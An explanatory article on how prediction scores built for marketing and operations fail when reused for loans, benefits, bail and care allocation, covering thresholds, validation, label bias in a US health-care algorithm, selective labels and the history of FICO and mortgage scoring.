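# When prediction tools built for marketing and operations are used for high-stakes decisions

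## What does it mean for a prediction tool to change use?

A prediction tool is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a person or case to estimate how likely an outcome is. Companies have used such tools for decades to choose who receives a catalogue, which advertisement to show and how much work to expect next month. Lenders, employers, welfare agencies and courts now use the same kind of tool to decide on loans, jobs, benefits and bail, and some of those tools, or parts of them, started out in marketing and operations. *Change of use* means using a method, product, dataset or component (a part of a larger system) for a purpose other than the one its makers built and tested it for.

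### Scores and thresholds

Most prediction tools produce a score, usually a probability or a rank. To build such a tool, a developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, such as customers who did or did not reply to a letter. The developer chooses a *target variable*, the measured outcome the model will predict, and runs a statistical procedure to find which recorded details were associated with that outcome and how much weight to give each. The tool then applies those weights to a new person's details to calculate that person's score.

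*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, uses the example of a car insurer. The insurer looks up how often past policyholders with a bright red sports car had accidents and quotes a new applicant with such a car a higher price. Because the prediction is based on the records of similar people, it can be right about them on average but wrong about the applicant, who may be a superb driver. The choice of what to predict also matters. A college that wants able students might train a model to predict their grades, and the weight given to each part of an application would then depend on the data. Often the model predicts whatever has already been recorded. Police forces have data on arrests, so models predict arrests, although many crimes lead to none.

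A score has no effect until someone acts on it, which requires a *threshold*, the score above which the user acts. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a doctor who might suggest a biopsy to any man whose estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates risk, a man whose true risk is 6% may get a score above 10%, and the clinic will perform many unnecessary biopsies. A *false positive* is a person whom the model flags but for whom the predicted outcome is not true. A lower threshold catches more of the real cases but also produces more false positives. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so the user cannot determine it from the score alone.

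### Low and high stakes

Three tests help to tell a low-stakes prediction from a high-stakes decision: how much an error harms the person, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the person can contest it. Nobody can give back a month that someone spent in jail because of an error, whereas a person who gets an unwanted letter can throw it away, and the sender can leave that address out of the next mailing.

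A tool's two kinds of error may do different amounts of harm. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) compares an automated CV screen with a risk assessment in a criminal court. If the screen lets a weak candidate through (a false positive), the employer loses a little interview time, whereas a good candidate it rejects is out of the process. In court, a false positive may be the more serious error, because it keeps someone locked up.

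On the third test, Barocas and colleagues point out that large organisations commonly let people see the grounds for a decision, challenge it and correct mistakes, and that automation can remove these opportunities. An applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in a credit file, but an automated application may not allow this. They also cite software that a state used to decide who should get a paid caregiver. In a field about foot problems, an assessor entered that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. That software applied fixed rules, but a score based on a closed list of inputs has the same weakness.

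The tests sometimes conflict. A person who is never shown an advertisement cannot contest that choice, but usually loses little by it unless the advertisement was for a job or a flat. *High-stakes decision* therefore means a decision that can deny a person credit, work, benefits or liberty, and *low-stakes prediction* means a prediction whose errors do little harm and are easy to reverse.

### Three routes

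Some tools change use because people copy the method. The builders of early credit scores, for example, adopted a general statistical technique for sorting cases into groups. *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) reproduces a passage from Mark Andrejevic's book *Infoglut* that shows the thinking behind such copying. The passage quotes a specialist named McCue, who says that the tools for judging credit risk, or for finding customers about to switch phone company, can also help fight terrorism.

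In other cases a vendor takes its product or expertise into a new market. Palantir, a US data-analysis and defence firm, did so when it partnered with the United Nations World Food Programme to streamline logistics. Kornweitz discusses this case in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*.

In the third route, a developer buys or downloads a component that someone else made and builds it into a new system. This happened with Experian's Mosaic, a marketing classification of households that a British police force used as an input to a risk model. This route is probably the hardest to see from outside, because the finished system has a new name and its user may never have dealt with the component's maker.

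### Validation

*Validation* is evidence that a score supports a stated decision about a stated population. NIST, the US government's standards institute, takes its wording from the international quality standard ISO 9000, which defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Psychologists use a similar idea. APA's *Validity*, a chapter of the joint standards for educational and psychological testing, treats validation as building and weighing arguments for and against a proposed interpretation of test scores and their relevance to a proposed use. A test of conscientiousness might be used for counselling, hiring or basic research, and what the evidence has to show depends on the use.

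The first version of those standards dates from 1954. The chair of the committee that wrote it later recalled, in a National Academies Press volume, that an earlier committee had suggested a seal of approval for high-quality tests. The chair's committee rejected the suggestion from the start, mainly because any test has many possible uses and no seal could separate the sound uses from the unsound ones.

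Medical statisticians Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a model that did well in one study may do badly elsewhere: patients differ between places, clinics measure things differently, and both change over time. They describe a model for predicting death among hospital patients with Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Overall, about 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. For a new hospital or region, the plausible range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model could not know whether it would predict too many deaths or too few.

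A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish patients from 2001 to 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so checking only the ranking would have missed the problem. But a doctor using a fixed risk threshold would have put more and more patients on the wrong side of it.

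In both examples, the old evidence failed even though doctors were still estimating the same outcome for the same broad kind of patient. A change of use usually alters more than that: the people, the outcome that matters and the action that follows. Van Calster and colleagues recommend *local validation*, a new study in the population and setting where the tool will be used, before anyone adopts a model. Calling a tool "validated" therefore means little without saying for which decision, about whom and when. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a 2024 guide for medical researchers, cautions that people may wrongly take "validated" as a sign of approval for use in the clinic.

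### The portability trap

Scholars have described changes of use before, under several names. Selbst and colleagues coined "portability trap" for the failure to understand that an algorithmic solution designed for one social context may mislead, lose accuracy or do harm in another. They trace the trap first to the culture of computer science, where programmers learn early to make code as abstract as possible so that it can be reused, and come to see reusable code as more useful, more skilful and even more beautiful. Machine learning strengthens this habit because the field classifies problems by learning task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will make a bad employee are all "binary classification", so a better algorithm for one looks like a better algorithm for all three. Widely used software libraries such as scikit-learn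 and TensorFlow are designed to make such reuse easy.

The trap can occur within a single field. Two court districts may differ enough in their local concerns about fairness that a system suited to one does not suit the other. Engineers have techniques for adapting a model to new data, but these represent a new context only as a shift in the statistics of inputs and outcomes. Selbst and colleagues think this leaves out most of what changes. As an example, they cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The designers had assumed different electrical standards and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the current.

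Selbst and colleagues base their argument on theory and examples, and did not measure a tool before and after it moved to a new context. Most of the argument concerns guarantees of fairness, and it applies less directly to whether a model still predicts well after the move. At one point they write that moving a tool to a different context will "always" disrupt the outcome its designers intended, but their examples do not support so broad a claim. Their explanation of why engineers favor portable tools does not depend on that claim.

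### Function creep

"Function creep" is an older and looser term, common in writing on surveillance and data protection. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but none had analysed it, and proposed defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The change is imperceptible in that each step looks like a small extension of the last, though the system ends up doing something different in kind. A longer abstract, reprinted as The Living Library's *The Concept of Function Creep*, uses this feature to distinguish creep from innovation. Creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because nobody has acknowledged that the change is large enough to need discussion.

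Kornweitz objects that this treats normal changes as exceptions. A system that controls workers' access to a site can later track their attendance or check whether they wear face masks, and face recognition and similar systems sell partly because they can take on new functions. On this view, a "proper activity" is whatever the dominant parties say it is. The objection is strong against the definition's phrase "proper activity", especially for a method or a software library, which has no proper activity to begin with. It is weaker against Koops's main point, because a routine change can still go undiscussed.

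In Kornweitz's chief example, the World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir, and Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the government would suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to aid recipients' personal data. The danger came from a use that people could imagine, even though the software had not changed.

### The comparison with off-label drugs

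*Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019) describes models that a large laboratory trains once on a great deal of data and others then adapt. The usual method, fine-tuning, can leave most of the original model unchanged and retrain only the last layers on data for the new task. The paper estimates that this cost about $3 for one question-answering task with the language model BERT, while training RoBERTa, a model of the same family, from the beginning cost about $60,000. At these prices reuse is the obvious choice, and users may ask few questions about the model they are reusing. The PatentBERT paper, which adapted BERT to classify patents, described the original model's size and settings but did not discuss the data used to train it.

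Varshney and colleagues, relying on earlier research, suggest that fine-tuning may amplify biases in the original model. In one sentence, they compare this to the side effects of drugs that doctors prescribe "off-label". The comparison is appealing because in both cases something tested for one purpose is used for another.

The term "off-label" fits prediction tools less well than it first appears to. In the United States, a company may market a medicine or medical device only for uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved or otherwise cleared. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, which is called off-label use. This happens within a system that includes a label backed by evidence and a regulator that can follow up harm after sale. The prescriber also owes a duty to the patient, whereas a lender or employer who applies a score is mostly serving its own interests.

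Most software has no approved label. The clear exception is the AI-enabled medical device, which needs FDA clearance like any other device, so *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) can use "off-label" literally. For AI systems, a researcher interviewed in MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs?* (2024) proposed FDA-style labels that would state the time, place and manner of intended use. Developers do publish "model cards", which list suitable uses, but they generally write these themselves, and Varshney and colleagues noted that a card does not capture how a model's behaviour may change after fine-tuning. The concept of "intended purpose" in EU law comes closer to a label.

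The three ideas also focus on different people. Suppose a public agency buys a marketing classification and builds it into its own model. The portability trap concerns the designers who assumed the classification would work anywhere. Function creep fits poorly, because the seller's system still serves advertisers and the new activity belongs to another system. The off-label comparison concerns the agency, but the classification has no approved use to compare with the agency's. "Change of use" covers the whole case and leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

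People often adapt a tool to uses its makers did not plan. Varshney and colleagues recall that American farmers used the Model T Ford to drive washing machines, butter churns and wood saws, and that Ford later made conversion kits for it. Within a year of the release of the language model BERT, other people had adapted it for clinical medicine and scientific research. A change of use is not in itself a fault, but the earlier validation no longer covers what the tool is doing, so someone has to supply new evidence. A farmer could see at once whether the engine turned the churn, whereas a lender who refuses an applicant does not usually learn whether that person would have repaid, and so may not notice that the score is working badly.

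## Why can a score that works for mailings fail in a serious decision?

A model can be wrong about most of the people it selects and still be worth using if each error does little harm. Most households that receive a catalogue order nothing from it, but the company can still make money. If a benefits agency used an equally accurate model to choose whose payments to stop, the harm from the same proportion of errors could far outweigh the good from the correct selections.

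### The threshold rule

Suppose a model gives a person a probability p of having the predicted outcome, and the user can either act or do nothing. Let C_FP be the cost of one false positive and C_FN the cost of one missed case. If the user acts, the person is a false positive with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the user does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

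(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the threshold, which depends only on the costs of the two errors. The rule also requires *calibrated* probabilities, meaning, for example, that about 6% of the people to whom the model gives a 6% chance must have the outcome.

Suppose a company could write to 100,000 households, of which 2% would respond. That 2% is the *base rate*, the share of a population in which the predicted outcome occurs. Each letter costs 1 and each response earns 40. A wasted letter loses 1, and failing to write to a household that would have responded loses 39, so the threshold for sending a letter is a 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%, chance of a response. Writing to every household would lose money, because the letters would cost 100,000 and earn only 80,000. But if a model ranks the households and the top tenth respond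 at 6%, writing only to those 10,000 households costs 10,000 and earns 24,000, even though 94% of the letters get no response.

### The same ranking applied to benefit claims

Suppose an agency has a fraud model that ranks people equally well. It scores 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are committing fraud, and flags the 10% with the highest scores.

| | Mailing | Benefit claims |
|---|---|---|
| People in the top tenth | 10,000 | 10,000 |
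| Correct selections | 600 households respond | 600 frauds found |
| False positives | 9,400 wasted letters | 9,400 honest claimants flagged |
| Missed cases | 1,400 possible responses | 1,400 frauds |
| Threshold | 2.5% | 50%, if both errors are equally bad |

If a wrongful stop is as bad as a missed fraud, the agency should stop payments only when the probability of fraud is above 50%. A claimant with the average risk of the top tenth has a 6% chance of being a fraudster, so the agency should not cut that person off. Stopping payments to the whole top tenth would produce 10,800 errors (9,400 wrongful stops and 1,400 missed frauds), compared with 2,000 missed frauds if the agency did nothing, so it would do better not to use the model. To justify stopping payments at a 6% risk, a missed fraud would have to be almost 16 times as bad as a wrongful stop. If a wrongful stop is ten times as bad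 as a missed fraud, the threshold rises to 91%. A few claimants at the very top of the ranking might exceed that, but the agency would need evidence that the model's highest probabilities are calibrated.

The low base rate of fraud causes much of the trouble. The score flags 30% of the fraudsters (600 of 2,000) and 9.6% of the honest claimants (9,400 of 98,000), so a fraudster is about 3.1 times as likely to be flagged. A flag multiplies the odds of fraud by this figure, called the likelihood ratio, raising them from 2:98 to about 6:94. Reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 49. If 20% of claimants were committing fraud, the same flag would be right about 44% of the time.

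Flagging the top tenth may still make sense if a flag leads only to a careful human check. Suppose payments continue during the check, each check costs 50 and stopping a fraud saves 2,000. The ratio of cost to saving is the same as for the letters, so the threshold is again 2.5%. Checking 10,000 people costs 500,000 and saves up to 1.2 million. The benefit depends heavily on how accurate the checks are. If officials find all 600 frauds but also wrongly confirm 5% of the honest claimants they check, they will cut off 470 innocent people. Together with the 1,400 missed frauds, that makes 1,870 errors, which is hardly better than the 2,000 from doing nothing, even before counting the cost of the checks.

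A mailing company bears the losses from both kinds of error, so it has a reason to set the threshold correctly. When an agency wrongly stops a claimant's payments, the harm falls mainly on the claimant. An agency that counts only its own losses will therefore set the threshold for stopping payments too low, however good its model is.

### A target that does not match the decision

The arithmetic so far assumes that the model predicts what the decision is about. In direct mail this is nearly true, because the company wants orders and has records of orders. Elsewhere, as with arrests and crime, the record may be only a stand-in. When the recorded outcome differs systematically from the outcome of interest, statisticians speak of *label bias*. (Language models, which developers first train to predict text, raise this problem too.)

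The best-documented example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these tools. Government Technology identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro, and Senator Wyden (2024) named the developer as Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary.

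The tool's stated goal was already to find patients with complex needs, so using it to decide who received extra care was not clearly a change of use. But it predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, a figure that insurance claims record anyway. A prediction suited to an insurer's budget was therefore used to allocate care.

The researchers obtained the scores of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the data used to calculate them and the patients' later outcomes. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider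 those above the 55th. The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score during the year the score was supposed to predict.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. They also had higher cholesterol and more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore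 tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so it shows the size of the gap, not what a better model would achieve.

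In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of changing the target. They trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7% respectively of each model's top 3%. The top group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total cost model but 12.1% under the chronic conditions model, while its share of all active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%.

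Doctors who reviewed the patients corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands would have raised the share to 26.9%. Human review helps only if the reviewer has and uses information that the score lacks.

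### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost and left the rest of the model unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target was an experiment, and the researchers hoped to build the improvement into a later version of the product.

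On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. There is little evidence about what has happened since. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to a US Senate committee, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use and that many developers described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He gave no count, and he disclosed that he had co-founded a company that offers a free service for evaluating such algorithms.

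Researchers still build cost predictors to help choose patients for care management. *Identifying persistent high-cost patients in the hospital for care management* presents two models that predict which hospital patients will continue to have high costs, and recommends further research on using them to find candidates for care management. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for spotting a bad prediction target, which could tell the biased cost target from a fairer one with a sample of 1,024 patients.

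*When is automated decision making legitimate?* questions the usual account of the case, which is that the developers overlooked racial differences in spending. The health system's real goal may have been to reduce costs, regardless of who benefited. The target would then have matched the goal, and the goal itself would have been at fault. The study's data don't show what managers wanted, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme aimed partly to cut costs, which made the choice of target seem reasonable.

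Even a perfect measure of illness would not always identify the patients whom extra care helps most, because they are not always the sickest. Similarly, a police force that predicts crime accurately may make more arrests without preventing any crime. An organisation generally needs an experiment, not a more accurate prediction, to find out whether an intervention works and for whom.

### When more data makes the prediction worse

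Marketers often add every data field they can buy. This is sensible when the model predicts the outcome they care about, such as an order, because an extra field usually helps and a good statistical procedure will mostly ignore it if it doesn't. It can fail when there is label bias, meaning that the recorded outcome is a distorted measure of the one that matters, as arrests are of crime. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows this with the example of two people who have identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little influence on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there detect a larger share of them. A model that includes the district will correctly give this person a higher chance of arrest, but a user who reads the score as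 a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a field out of a model can improve predictions of the true outcome. It does so if the model is linear in that field and, among people who are alike on the other fields, the field goes up with the recorded outcome but down with the true one, or the reverse. They tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Because nobody can observe all offending, they had to simulate it. Leaving out the district's policing level helped only under some assumptions about behaviour.

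Health data allowed a firmer test because the true outcome was on record. Using a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, the researchers trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 fields and the other on only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. The extra fields in a rich marketing file may therefore make high-stakes decisions worse, even if they help with the file's original use.

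### A different population

A score also depends on the people in the data behind it. Suppose the agency uses the fraud model in a new region where only 1% of claimants commit fraud, and the model ranks them about as well as before. About 3% of the top-scoring tenth will be fraudsters, but the model will still give that group an average fraud probability of about 6%. Any threshold the agency chose for the old region will flag people at about half the intended risk. The model that predicted deaths among Covid-19 patients made errors of this kind in several hospitals.

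A score's accuracy also depends on the mix of groups it is applied to. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, built a care-management model that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits rather than cost. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, checked it on 114,311 people. The predicted risks were still too low for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients, relative to white patients, and for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. At a hospital with more such patients, the average prediction from a model like this would be further off even if every group behaved exactly as before. Hospitals therefore need to validate a model on their own patients even when it does not predict cost.

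### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court or committed a crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail risk tools predict these same outcomes. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes appear in the data. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies that encountered it in lending, hiring, child welfare and policing. Since at least 1983, medical statisticians have known of a closely related problem called "verification bias", which arises when only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease.

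A lender that sees repayment only for the applicants it approves can know very little about the default rate among all applicants. Suppose it approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of the 6,000 (5%) default. It doesn't know how many of the other 4,000 would have defaulted, so the rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 3%, if none would have, to 43%, if all would have.

A mailing company can fill such a gap cheaply by writing to 1,000 randomly chosen low-ranked households and counting the replies, which costs at most 1,000. To learn the same thing, a lender must make loans it expects to lose money on, and a court must release people it considers dangerous. A benefits agency whose flags lead only to checks can fill the gap more easily, because it can also check a random sample of unflagged claimants.

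Lenders have long used a method called *reject inference* to estimate the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes a version in which a model trained on accepted applicants estimates outcomes for rejected ones. This requires assuming that rejected applicants behave like accepted applicants with the same recorded details, which is doubtful if a loan officer turned people down for unrecorded reasons.

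*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything relevant. One common correction gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones, so it cannot work if the organisation has never accepted anyone like that. The paper proposes using cases in which experts decide consistently. This can add information, but it relies on the experts being right when they agree.

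### Predictions that change the next data

When an organisation acts on a score, it changes the records it will use to train the next model. A patient who receives extra care because of a high score may stay out of hospital and then look low-risk in the new data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) attributes this problem to organisations seeing each person's outcome under only one of the possible decisions.

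Acting on a wrong prediction can also make it appear right. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offences, but police detect 20% of them in the first and 10% in the second because they patrol the first more heavily. A model trained on the resulting 200 and 100 arrests will rate the first district as twice as risky. If the police then assign patrols in that proportion, and detection is proportional to patrols, next year's arrests will again be 200 and 100, and the model will seem correct.

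*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an extreme case that combines this kind of feedback with unseen outcomes. A decision-maker accepts only people with a certain characteristic, and all of them turn out well. Each retraining on those people raises the weight on the characteristic, until it reaches the maximum the model allows. The data would be the same however the rejected people would have turned out, so the model's growing confidence is not evidence about them.

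People may also adapt to a score. Few households would change their habits to receive a catalogue, but a student, a job applicant or a borrower has good reason to work out what raises a score. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of essay-marking software that rewards sophisticated vocabulary. The software's marks may match teachers' marks fairly well at first, because better writers tend to use such words. Once students know this, they can add long words without improving their arguments, and the score becomes a weaker guide to the quality of an essay. Some adaptation is welcome, as when a borrower pays bills on time to improve a credit score. It becomes a problem when people can change an input without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict.

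### What a good AUC shows

Developers often summarise a model's accuracy with the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, cites a standard under which 0.70 or more counts as "adequate". If the scores of people with and without the outcome follow bell curves of equal width, the mailing model in the worked example and the fraud model that wrongly flags 9,400 people both have an AUC of about 0.71.

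A good AUC is evidence that a model ranks cases well. An agency that can make 10,000 checks, and will do nothing beyond checking, has a reason to prefer a model with an AUC of 0.71 to choosing at random. But as the outcome becomes rarer, a flag is less likely to be right, even if the AUC stays the same. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that with an AUC of 0.70, a "high-risk" flag is right about 70% of the time when half of the population has the outcome, about 25% of the time when 10% do, and about 10% of the time when 3% do. The paper limits its conclusions to decisions that require high confidence about one individual, such as preventive detention, and does not treat risk tools as useless in general.

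The AUC also doesn't measure whether probabilities are calibrated. The heart-surgery model EuroSCORE kept ranking patients well while it increasingly overstated their risk. And because the AUC covers the whole ranking, two models with the same AUC may perform differently in the top tenth, which is the part that matters to a user who acts only on those cases.

Finally, developers can calculate an AUC only from the outcomes they have. If those come only from accepted or tested people, the figure may not hold for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites 2023 medical research that found testing a model only on patients with known outcomes could substantially distort its apparent performance. The recorded outcome may also be the wrong one, in which case a model can do well on any measure of accuracy by predicting the wrong thing. The Society of Actuaries compared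 ten widely used health-risk tools, including the one Obermeyer's team later studied, by how accurately they predicted cost. That comparison could not have shown that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

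## How did scores for selecting customers come to decide on loans, insurance and jobs?

American lenders were giving loan applicants points by the 1930s, more than forty years before scores were used to choose who should receive a mailed credit-card offer. Card mailings then changed the kind of score a lender could buy. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, had insisted that every lender needed its own model. It gave up that principle while helping banks choose names for card offers, and that change led to the single score that different lenders now use for most Americans.

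### Good loans and bad loans

Spiegel, a Chicago mail-order company, and some banks and finance companies were among the first to score credit applicants. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how these firms gave points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, and offered credit to anyone whose total passed a threshold. They chose these items partly because they saw them as signs of good character.

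David Durand, a doctoral student, tested such beliefs in *How Risks Can Be Studied* (1941) by comparing records of loans that lenders had classed as good with records of loans they had classed as bad. In one New England bank's sample of 100 good and 100 bad loans, the good borrowers had spent an average of 10.76 years in their occupation and the bad ones 7.16. Refusing everyone with less than ten years would have removed 78% of the bad loans, but also 54.5% of the good ones. If 2% of all loans were bad, a figure Durand used for illustration, the bank would have turned away about 34 good borrowers for every bad one.

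Durand also noticed an early form of the selective labels problem, because the samples contained only accepted applicants. If lenders had screened carefully for steady work, length of service might look unimportant among their borrowers even though it mattered a great deal among all applicants. Durand therefore warned that a weak result was a reason not to increase the weight on a factor, but not a reason to reduce it. Kiviat writes that academics found the study interesting but lenders largely ignored it.

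### A scorecard for each lender

William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their company in California in 1956. Both worked in operations research, a field developed in the military that uses mathematics to plan practical operations. Martha Poon's dissertation, *What lenders see*, treats their scorecard as a prime example of military-inspired methods moving into civilian business. One of their first jobs was a billing system for the Hilton hotels' new credit card.

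When Fair, Isaac and Company turned to choosing borrowers, it wrote to fifty large lenders and got one reply, from American Investment, a finance company in St. Louis. By 1958 it had supplied American Investment with two scorecards, one for customers in and around the city and one for the rest of the state. For *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, Poon (2007) interviewed former Fair, Isaac staff about how they made the scorecards. Analysts photographed a lender's paper files, and women working at home turned the handwriting into codes. Using the finished printed card, a clerk asked the applicant a set of questions, looked up the points for each answer and added them.

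The scorecard used data on a lender's past customers to estimate the odds that an applicant would default, and the lender used that estimate to decide whether to grant a loan. The prediction suited the decision well, except that the data didn't include outcomes for rejected applicants. Fair Isaac held that a scorecard worked only for the population and type of credit in its data, so a model built for one lender was no use to another. The company had a financial interest in this view because it charged about $32,000 a model, but its own tests supported the claim.

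### Choosing names for card offers

Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments and sell them to lenders. Fair Isaac had advertised its scorecards partly as a way to avoid buying bureau reports, which cost two or three dollars each. In the late 1970s, after a suggestion from a client at a Kansas bank, the company began building PreScore, a score based on bureau files alone.

Banks used PreScore mainly to choose people for unsolicited credit-card offers. Previously, they had given the bureaus lists of requirements, and anyone who failed even one was left out of the mailing. A Fair Isaac analyst complained in 1986 that such rules also excluded many good prospects. PreScore weighed the items together and ranked people, so a bank could raise or lower its threshold. It predicted default, unlike the mailing model in the earlier worked example, which predicted response. People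 whom a bank left out could still apply in the ordinary way.

At first Fair Isaac built a separate PreScore for each bank. But the credit bureaus recorded different things in different ways, so a national lender had to buy several scorecards. Clients asked for something simpler, and after some internal resistance the company agreed to build one generic model for each bureau from a sample of that bureau's files. Each model ran on the bureau's computers, and lenders sent in lists of names. Even a lender with too few records to build a model could now use one, but it also lacked the records to check that model.

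Experian, one of the three big credit bureaus, still sells prescreening as a way to cut mailing costs. Marketers also use credit data collected for lending. Upturn's *Knowing the Score* (2014) describes bureaus avoiding legal limits on the use of individual files by selling slightly aggregated data, such as the finances of a household instead of a person.

### One score for every lender

The next product was the score itself, a number that lenders bought for each person. By 1991 Fair Isaac had a model inside each of the three remaining national bureaus. It was not the first company to work this way, but it had already built scorecards for almost every important American lender. It persuaded large clients such as Citibank and American Express to demand its scores, and the bureaus had little choice but to supply them. It also scaled the three models so that the same number meant the same level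 of risk at each bureau.

Besides accepting or refusing applicants, lenders began using the score to set credit limits and interest rates and to decide which overdue accounts to send to collectors. Poon points out that people's understanding of the score changed too. Under the old scorecards, one person had a different risk at every lender, because each scorecard compared that person with a different set of customers. Once every lender saw much the same number, it looked like a fact about the person.

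### Mortgages

The US government set up Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae to buy mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to lend again, so the two companies' rules shape how most of the industry works. In the early 1990s Freddie Mac was automating its checks and wanted credit information that mortgage brokers could not alter. Brokers merged each applicant's files from several credit bureaus and could "cleanse" the result before anyone assessed it.

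According to *From New Deal institutions to capital markets* (Poon, 2009), Fair Isaac had hoped to build a mortgage score from these merged files, but Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae would not accept one because they knew that brokers tampered with the data. Freddie Mac instead chose the existing bureau score, although Fair Isaac had designed it for credit cards, small loans and other consumer credit. In a letter of 11 July 1995, Freddie Mac gave 660 as the approximate threshold for a "prime" loan, and Fannie Mae adopted the same figure in October.

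There was some evidence for this change of use. Freddie Mac compared scores with foreclosures and found that borrowers below 620 were 18 times as likely to lose their homes as borrowers above 660. This is strong evidence that the score ranked mortgage borrowers usefully, but it doesn't show how well 660 in particular separated them. Freddie Mac intended 660 as a soft minimum, to be considered alongside other inputs such as income and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Lenders and investors soon treated it as the border between prime and "subprime" borrowers.

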